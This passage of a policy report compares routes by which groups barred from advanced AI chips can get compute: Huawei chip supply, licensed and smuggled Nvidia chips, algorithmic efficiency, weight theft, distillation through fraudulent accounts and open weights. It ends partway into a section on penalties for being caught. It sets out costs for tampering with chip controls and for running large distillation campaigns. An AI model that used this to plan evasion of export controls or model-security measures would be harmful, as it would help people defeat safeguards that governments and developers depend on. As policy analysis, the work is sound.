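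If buyers could get all the 910Cs they wanted at that price, few would pay $350,000 for each chip in a smuggled B300 server. Some must be willing to pay a lot for Nvidia's software and faster chips. But many probably can't get enough 910Cs, because Huawei makes them with foreign parts that are running out.

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other beside the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market, and the United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then. Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026, and estimates Huawei's production this year from the memory it can get:

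| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

That is 1.5 million chips, but only 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year.

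Other estimates differ widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) about 300,000 Ascends for 2026 unless smuggling or new Chinese HBM filled the gap. Epoch AI thinks the remaining stockpile was enough for a similar number, 280,000 910Cs, so the two differ mainly over what Huawei can add to that. Even with a deliberately generous figure of two million chips, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power.

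Huawei's expected revenue suggests that 1.5 million may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips this year. At the prices of early 2026, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in slightly more than that, and the 950DTs would add another $12 billion at the September price. Huawei may be selling fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, but it may instead be giving large customers a discount, keeping many chips for its own cloud service, or receiving much of the money for the 950DT next year.

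The processor is also hard to manufacture. The 950 series depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC fits only half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, can with the process for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

SMIC also has to throw away dies (pieces of silicon) that have defects. The share that works, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres with the same density of defects. By the same arithmetic, the yield would be about 18% for dies the size of those in the 910C and 35% for the smaller ones in the 950. This is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller, even though each then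 does less work.

Production is also slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with three months on similar TSMC processes. A buyer that needs more chips quickly therefore has to take them from someone else.

A company that wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 200,000 950DTs. That is more than 60% of Epoch AI's estimate of this year's production, and DeepSeek already wants half of that production. A government could order Huawei to serve it first, but Chinese companies would then go without those chips. Output should grow as Chinese memory makers expand, although Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM.

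Buying memory on the grey market can raise output sooner, but Reuters reports that it typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of what four large US chip designers spent on components at the end of 2025. At that share, tripling the memory price would more than double the cost of a chip's components.

### What subsidies hide

The price of an Ascend chip may not cover what it costs China to make one. China's third national chip fund started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $51 billion, and local governments can help with land, loans and cheap electricity. Huawei and SMIC don't publish how much of this support goes into each chip.

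Suppose the state pays $15,000 towards each 950DT. A company still pays $57,000 per chip over three years, and 10<sup>25</sup> calculations at 30% utilisation still cost it $44 million. The country as a whole pays $72,000 per chip and $56 million for the same calculations. A company choosing between routes can therefore use the price it pays, but a government should add the subsidy.

Government support should count toward the cost only when it pays for additional chips, because the government won't get back what it has already spent on factories, whichever route it takes. Cheap electricity makes little difference, since halving the bill saves about $1,000 per chip over three years.

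Subsidies don't necessarily make chips cheap for the buyer. When chips are scarce, Huawei can charge what buyers will pay and keep the savings from subsidies, and it may be doing so now. Buyers also have to pay engineers to rewrite and debug software for Huawei's chips, which the chip price doesn't include. If Beijing orders companies to use Chinese chips, they have to pay for that work even when a foreign chip would have been cheaper.

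### The Nvidia chips that China may buy

For a buyer with the required permission from both the United States and China, the cheapest option is a licensed H200. If a server with eight H200s costs $300,000, the price used earlier for the smuggling cases, each H100-equivalent costs about $11,000 more than it would with legally bought B300s, before duties.

The US Commerce Department had approved sales to ten Chinese firms by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James. *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that licence conditions include independent testing and assurances about supply in the United States. The checks on buyers may be weak. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which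 found that the department had approved sales to a firm whose office near Beijing appeared vacant and whose owners had links to an investment fund on the department's own blacklist.

Beijing has been more restrictive. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted them to use Chinese chips first for serving models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The government worries about depending on US technology, and H200 purchases could reduce Huawei's sales.

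Few H200s have therefore reached the mainland. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a senior US official told Congress in mid-July that exports so far had been "minimal". By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s later that month.

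The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Using them there isn't practical, because at 700 watts each the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says Hong Kong can't supply enough power. If Beijing let them in, ten firms could have 60,000 each, and the price of smuggled chips would probably fall sharply.

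H200s obtained without permission are much more expensive. At the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight of them, which was three times the price a year earlier. That makes the extra cost about $85,000 per H100-equivalent, somewhat less than for a smuggled B300. In a public purchase that month, a Chinese university paid or agreed to pay about $65,000 each for two H200 cards without a server. EconoTimes couldn't establish where the cards came from.

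Chinese companies can also buy weaker Nvidia cards that need no US licence. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion, or about $11,700 per card. In 2023 BIS set the limit for unlicensed sales at 4,800 points, and an H100 scores about 16,000 on the same scale. If that limit still applies, each card provides at most 0.3 H100-equivalents, so one H100-equivalent costs at least $39,000, excluding the server and network.

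Even so, 3 million such cards could provide up to 900,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Huawei's production for the year. They would be more useful for serving models than for training large ones, because workstation cards usually lack the fast direct links that let many chips work as one. Downing also reported in November that these cards were running short, so some of those ordered may not be delivered.

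If the United States made operating licences a condition of sale for Nvidia's chips, Huawei's chips still wouldn't need them, which would give Beijing another reason to favour Huawei.

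## Can better algorithms take the place of chips?

A developer that can't get more chips can try to do more with the ones it has by improving algorithmic efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts one model as more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute, in training or in use. Gains can come from new model designs, better training data or a better split of the compute budget between model size and the amount of data.

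The usual way to combine chips and methods is to multiply them:

effective compute = *C* × *A*

*C* is the number of chips in H100-equivalents, and *A* is the efficiency of the developer's methods, excluding utilisation, relative to a reference method. A developer with 1,000 chips and an *A* of 2 gets the results that the reference method would get from 2,000 chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likens this effect to an increase in the developer's hardware.

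### Fewer chips, or more valuable ones

A better algorithm is a direct substitute for chips when a developer wants one particular model. Suppose training that model takes 10,000 H100-equivalents with today's methods. If *A* doubles, 5,000 are enough. At the black-market price of early November 2026, about $156,000 per H100-equivalent, the developer saves $780 million.

But the same algorithm also doubles what every remaining chip can do, including any that an attacker might unlock. If the value of effective compute is *V*(*C* × *A*), one more chip adds roughly *A* × *V*′(*C* × *A*), where *V*′ is the value of one more unit of effective compute. When *A* doubles, each chip supplies twice as many units, but each unit is usually worth less than before. The result depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value:

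| How value grows with effective compute | Effect of doubling *A* on the value of one more chip |
|---|---|
| Not at all, once the developer reaches a fixed goal | Falls to zero |
| By the same amount with every doubling | No change |
| With the square root | Rises by 41% |
| In proportion | Doubles |

Compute prices are weak evidence of which row describes most buyers. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that these prices might be trending up, as one would expect if algorithms were improving rapidly relative to the supply of chips. If most buyers had fixed goals and stopped buying when they reached them, prices would fall. But growing demand for AI services could also explain a rise.

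*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance.

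For example, suppose a small group has 1,000 chips, a leading company has 100,000, and a capability requires 5,000. If everyone's efficiency rises fivefold, the small group can reach that capability. But the company now has the equivalent of 500,000 chips, and its lead over the group is still a hundredfold.

The lead from a larger compute budget matters less if the task has a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute adds almost nothing. But leading companies keep some of their best methods secret, which widens their lead.

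### How fast efficiency improves

The usual starting point is Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It fitted a formula to results from about 230 language models released between 2012 and 2023, predicting each model's error from its size, training data and year. The compute needed to reach a given level of error halved every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

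Later estimates are even further apart. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites figures from 3x to 60x a year. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

The 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed without each improvement. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 times because they partly overlapped. Even after adding improvements they hadn't tested, the researchers could account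 for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

They then compared the transformer and the LSTM at several sizes. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of nearly all current language models and replaced the older LSTM design. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023 and could account for a gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. But the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, over 30,000 times fewer than a model with a trillion, so the estimate depends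 on a very long extrapolation.

If they are right, *A* rises with *C*, so developers cannot all multiply their chips by the same number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a training run of 10<sup>20</sup> calculations and by 4 in one of 10<sup>25</sup>. The developer doing the larger run has 100,000 times as much compute as the developer doing the smaller one, but about 360,000 times as much effective compute. An attacker short of chips would therefore gain less from new methods than the headline rates suggest.

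Data may be an exception. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, about seven hours' work for one H100, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. A small group can download the same datasets. But Patel and Han think that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that much research on model design has gone into making large training runs possible at all.

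*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found far larger gains for modest levels of capability. It estimates that the compute needed to reach them fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. Methods that all developers shared account for a factor of only 7.5. The rest came from differences between developers, which reached a factor of 61, and between individual models. The 8,000 is therefore a best case that an attacker with average methods shouldn't expect. The study attributes most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold.

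### What OpenAI's loss data add

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. The loss measures how badly they do this, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).

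The research group METR analysed the results for 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on the method used to fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

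A curve of loss against time can't separate the effects of *A* and *C*. If better algorithms caused all of the improvement, limits on chips would be becoming less effective very quickly. But in *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a lot of unused computing capacity at about the same time. On this account, chips caused part of the improvement, and the rest came from a backlog that OpenAI can clear only once.

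Other measures also show less of a jump. Techkoll reports that two broad indices of AI capability show no matching break in trend, and that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's test sample is small.

Loss also doesn't reflect some kinds of progress. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of that improvement came after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later training.

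Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much models improve without better pretraining. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same pretraining loss improved 52% as fast as the best ones overall. An attacker who can't pretrain a better model could therefore still make progress, although reinforcement learning also takes chips. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

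### Can an attacker buy efficiency?

Some efficiency gains cost almost nothing to adopt, because once a company publishes a method, others can copy it by reading the paper and rewriting some software. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and Pilz and colleagues report that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

But a published method improves unlocked, smuggled and rented chips by roughly the same factor, so it gives the attacker no reason to prefer one over another. It can still change how many chips the attacker needs. In the earlier invented example, an attacker who wants 10,000 chips pays an extra $12,000 per chip to tamper and $20,000 for the next-best route. If a new method halves the number of chips needed, the cost of developing the attack is spread over only 5,000 chips, and tampering costs $22,000 per chip. The attacker then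 takes the other route, even though the lock is no stronger.

To gain more than published methods offer, the attacker has to discover its own, which takes researchers and chips for their experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. At 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, a buyer can replace much of one input with the other when prices change.

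*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this elasticity from AI companies' use of researchers and computing power. The estimate was 2.58 when compute was measured as total research compute, which means a company would use about a sixth as much compute per researcher if the price of compute doubled relative to wages. But when compute was measured by how many experiments close to the size of a leading model it could run, the estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve little without more chips.

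The difference depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If the best new methods show their value only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, researchers need large experiments to find them. The study can't settle this because it treats all researchers as equally good, and because companies were expanding their computing power throughout, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

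AI systems now do some of the research, which provides a newer test. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without compute running short. Davidson takes this as evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, but not against one that appears later. The AI companies involved have enormous numbers of chips, so their experience is a poor guide for an attacker who has few.

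A shortage of chips may slow the discovery of better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. In their model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute growth, so a country whose chip supply grew more slowly would fall behind in both compute and algorithms. It could still copy methods that others publish.

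An attacker can't look up what a better algorithm would cost. METR has proposed comparing the cost of achieving the same improvement with AI systems and with people, and tried this on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results for AI underwhelming, though newer models may do better. Even with reliable cost figures from this contest, an attacker wouldn't know the cost of doubling the efficiency of a large training run.

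### When efficiency belongs in the benchmark

Suppose again that an attacker needs 10,000 chips for a fixed goal. The next-best route costs $50,000 per chip, including the chip's ordinary price of $30,000. The attacker can also pay $200 million for research that is certain to double the efficiency of its algorithms.

| Plan | Research | Chips and access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | None | $420 million for 10,000 chips | $420 million |
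| Research, then the next-best route | $200 million | $250 million for 5,000 chips | $450 million |
| Research, then tampering | $200 million | $260 million for 5,000 chips | $460 million |
| Next-best route | None | $500 million for 10,000 chips | $500 million |

Without tampering, the attacker's cheapest plan is research followed by the next-best route. This saves $50 million, which lowers the benchmark from $20,000 to $15,000 for each of the 10,000 chips the attacker originally needed. To deter tampering, the defender now has to raise the cost of developing the attack to $130 million instead of $180 million.

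If the research has a 50% chance of failing, the plan costs $575 million on average, because half the time the attacker pays for the research and still needs all 10,000 chips. The attacker would do better to skip the research, and the benchmark would go back to $20,000. So efficiency lowers the benchmark only if the attacker has a research project that has a good chance of success and that it wouldn't otherwise have paid for.

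More efficient algorithms can also make a small route to compute large enough. The US rule of November 2026 lets a data centre serve Chinese companies without a licence up to about 750 H100s. A training job that needs 3,000 H100s exceeds that limit, but it would just fit after a fourfold gain in efficiency. At the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024, that gain would take about 17 months. In the extreme case, *The Closing Window* considers a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer graphics chip. The benchmark for that model would be close to zero, and hardening data-centre chips would not help.

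An attacker racing the frontier, by contrast, has no number of chips at which it will stop. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it will still want every chip it can get, and its rivals will probably be using similar methods before long. Doubling efficiency also halves the cost of effective compute by every route, so tampering is still cheaper, at $6,000 per unit instead of $12,000, than the next-best route, which falls from $20,000 to $10,000. For this attacker, the benchmark should leave algorithms out and compare only ways of getting chips. The exception is a lab so short of good researchers that another $100 million would bring more progress if spent on methods than on chips.

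Companies that compete to sell the best model are clearly racing. A group that wants a model for one task, such as translating intercepted messages, has a fixed goal. Cyberattacks are harder to classify. A model that can find flaws in today's software may be enough for now, but Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use stronger models to find such flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. If they do, the attacker needs a better model every year, and more efficient algorithms no longer reduce the number of chips it needs.

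## Can copying or stealing a finished model take the place of compute?

Someone who copies a finished model can skip most of the computation needed to train one, because another developer has already done it. Running the copy still takes as many chips per answer as running the original.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, gives an idea of the two amounts. It has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. Each weight in use takes about two calculations, so running the model takes about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> calculations per token. Training takes about three times as many per token, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust the weights.

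If Moonshot trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, training took about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. With H100s running at 40% of full speed, this is 13 million chip-hours, or 5,400 H100s for 100 days. Someone who copies the model saves more than this, because developers also run many experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of research compute spending at each of the three companies it studied, which included the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

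Copying a model saves none of the compute needed to run it, which can also be large. At 20% of full speed, one H100-equivalent processes about 960 tokens per second, or 83 million a day. A service with 10 million users who each need 50,000 tokens a day would need about 6,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. In three months, the service would use as much chip time as the final training run.

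### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model. Helen Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model is several terabytes. The thief avoids months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and can modify the model freely.

The usual guide to the price of such a theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five classes of attacker by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each has a matching security level (SL), which is the protection likely to stop that attacker:

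| Attacker | Budget for one operation | Time | Level likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Up to $1,000 | Days | SL1 |
| Professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Up to $1 million | Months | SL3 |
| Leading state agency, routine operation | Up to $10 million | A year | SL4 |
| Leading state agency, top priority | Up to $1 billion | Years | SL5 |

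The budgets leave out what states have already spent on staff and infrastructure. The defender's task is broad, with 38 distinct kinds of attack listed in the report, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm that worked on the report with RAND.

AI companies don't publish which security level they have reached, but the best of them are probably below SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo called for a national effort to reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for that level, is still in its first revision. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what most needs doing, with help from more than 20 experts and leaders from industry and government, and concludes that states pose threats no AI company can handle alone. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells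 security services to these companies, but RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

Toner lists three thefts from the AI industry: a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google employee took confidential files about the company's AI chips, and hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data, in April 2026. None involved the weights of a leading model. But a state that had stolen weights would try to keep the theft secret, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that the weights are safe.

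If a $10 million operation has a one in ten chance of success, a state would spend $100 million on average for each model it stole. At the black-market price of early November, 5,400 H100-equivalents cost about $840 million, so theft would be much cheaper than training a similar model on smuggled chips. Renting enough H100 time for the final run at $3 an hour would cost only $39 million, but the state would also need researchers and experiments to produce a model as good as the stolen one.

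A thief might take a company's methods instead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that methods are harder to contain than weights, since an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. Like any other gain in algorithmic efficiency, stolen methods reduce the compute needed for the next model, but the thief still has to train it.

### Distilling a model from its outputs

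Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors train on their models' answers without permission.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the most detailed figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, describes 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives much larger numbers:

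| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

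Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of using more than 25,000 accounts, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. These are one company's findings about its competitors, and Anthropic supports export controls. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns.

Distillation is a cheap way to get training data. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns. The prices in Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, imply $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, the February data would have cost at most $3 million to $8 million, and the data from Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at most $30 million to $76 million. Lambert thinks getting access to a forbidden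 model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

Training on the data also takes little compute. For a model of Kimi's size, 400 billion tokens would take about 170,000 H100-hours, roughly 1% of the final training run. But that figure applies only if the distiller already has a capable model to improve. Toner stresses that distillation can shorten or replace some stages of training but can't produce a whole model.

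The later stages also need chips. The largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, and distilled data mostly serves as a starting point, according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by someone who distils models at the AI company Zyphra. Lambert notes that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's own attempts at tasks, which another model's answers can't replace.

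How much ability a student picks up depends on the task. For *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small model with 3 billion weights on worked solutions from three commercial models and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | School-level problems solved | Competition-level problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3% | 11% |
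| Worked solutions from commercial models | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The student improved greatly on the easy problems. On the hard ones, the worked solutions added little to what it had learned from final answers alone. Its starting scores were so low that it may not have been answering in the expected format before training, so part of the gain could come from learning that format.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a still smaller student to summarise texts. The student closed 92% of the gap to its teacher in summary length but only 12% in faithfulness to the original. Both students were thousands of times smaller than a leading model, which could probably learn much more from a teacher.

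*Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) found that a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that the best teacher is often a smaller model that one wouldn't expect. A distiller therefore has to experiment to find a good teacher, which takes more compute.

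Anthropic says that safety training doesn't carry over to distilled models. It also found in its own research that these models can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges used to train them contain little about those subjects. Anthropic doesn't say how large this effect is.

US officials disagree with some independent experts about how much distillation matters. In September the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and Lambert expects it to matter less as reinforcement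 learning grows. The cost of the remaining stages supports Toner and Lambert. The White House also acknowledged in April that distilled models fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Distilled data goes out of date when a better teacher appears. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller also depends on continued access to the teacher. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, and *The Distillation Game* found that a student learns something from summaries, but less than from full reasoning.

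Access to someone else's model can also save the compute needed to run one. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. The requests ran on Anthropic's chips, so this was a form of remote access, which lasts only until Anthropic blocks the accounts.

### Downloading open weights

Some developers publish their weights, so an attacker can download them for free instead of stealing them. The publisher can't take back copies that have already been downloaded.

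The main drawback of open models is that they lag behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score as the best closed model of 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI finds an average delay of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Companies may also have better models that they haven't released.

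A downloaded model stays the same while its competitors improve. Kimi was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. This doesn't matter to an attacker who only needs what Kimi can already do. An attacker trying to keep up with the frontier has to wait for the next release or train the model further, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.

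The publisher also decides what the model can do. 字母榜 reports that Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro before releasing it. An attacker that wants an ability the publisher removed has to train the model to restore it or get a different model.

Open weights also make theft less valuable. Stealing a model that is already on sale puts the thief only about three months ahead of someone who downloads Kimi, or perhaps eight to ten months on the measure that shows a larger gap. Theft is worth more if the developer has kept the model private.

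### A few users or ten million

Suppose two groups are barred from buying the best chips. One wants a model as good as Kimi for a few analysts, and the other wants to offer one to 10 million people.

The first group can run a copy on one server. At 4 bits each, the model's 3 trillion weights take up 1.5 terabytes, which fits in the server's memory of about 2.3 terabytes across eight B300 chips. The server counts as 18 H100-equivalents and can produce about 17,000 tokens per second, enough for hundreds of people at once.

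The second group needs about 6,000 H100-equivalents on average, and perhaps 12,000 for the busiest hours. The next table compares tampering and smuggling for each job. It uses the hypothetical attack that costs $100 million to develop and $2,000 per chip, and the extra cost of smuggling in early November, $125,000 per H100-equivalent.

| Job | H100-equivalents | Extra cost of tampering | Extra cost of smuggling |
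|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model in 100 days | 5,400 | $111 million | $675 million |
| Run a copy for a few users | 18 | $100 million | $2.3 million |
| Run a copy for 10 million users | 12,000 | $124 million | $1.5 billion |

If the first group had to train the model itself, it would have good reason to break the chips' controls. If it had a copy, it would have no good reason to spend $100 million on an attack when a smuggled server costs an extra $2.3 million. Even a $1 million attack wouldn't be worthwhile if the group could rent at $3 an hour per H100-equivalent, because renting 18 of them for three years costs only about $790,000 more than owning them legally. A single server is also far below the size at which the US rule of November 2026 requires a licence.

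The second group avoids the training run but still needs 12,000 H100-equivalents for as long as it offers the service. Tampering would cost it less than a tenth as much as smuggling. Renting 12,000 H100-equivalents for three years at $3 an hour each would cost about $520 million more than owning them legally, so tampering would also be cheaper than renting if the attack worked.

The number of users is only a rough guide to which group an attacker resembles. Ten people running 100,000 AI agents around the clock, each producing 50 tokens per second, would need about 5,200 H100-equivalents, almost as many as it takes to train the model in 100 days.

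## How does the risk of being caught change the comparison?

An attacker who unlocks 12,000 chips to serve 10 million users saves over a billion dollars compared with smuggling. But the attacker has to keep the tampering secret for as long as it uses the chips, and the cost of tampering given so far doesn't include what it would lose if caught.

### Adding the penalty to the price

The economist Gary Becker treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. The expected gain is what the offence brings in, minus the chance of conviction times the punishment. The same multiplication gives the expected penalty in a route's full cost:

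expected penalty = chance of being caught × loss if caught

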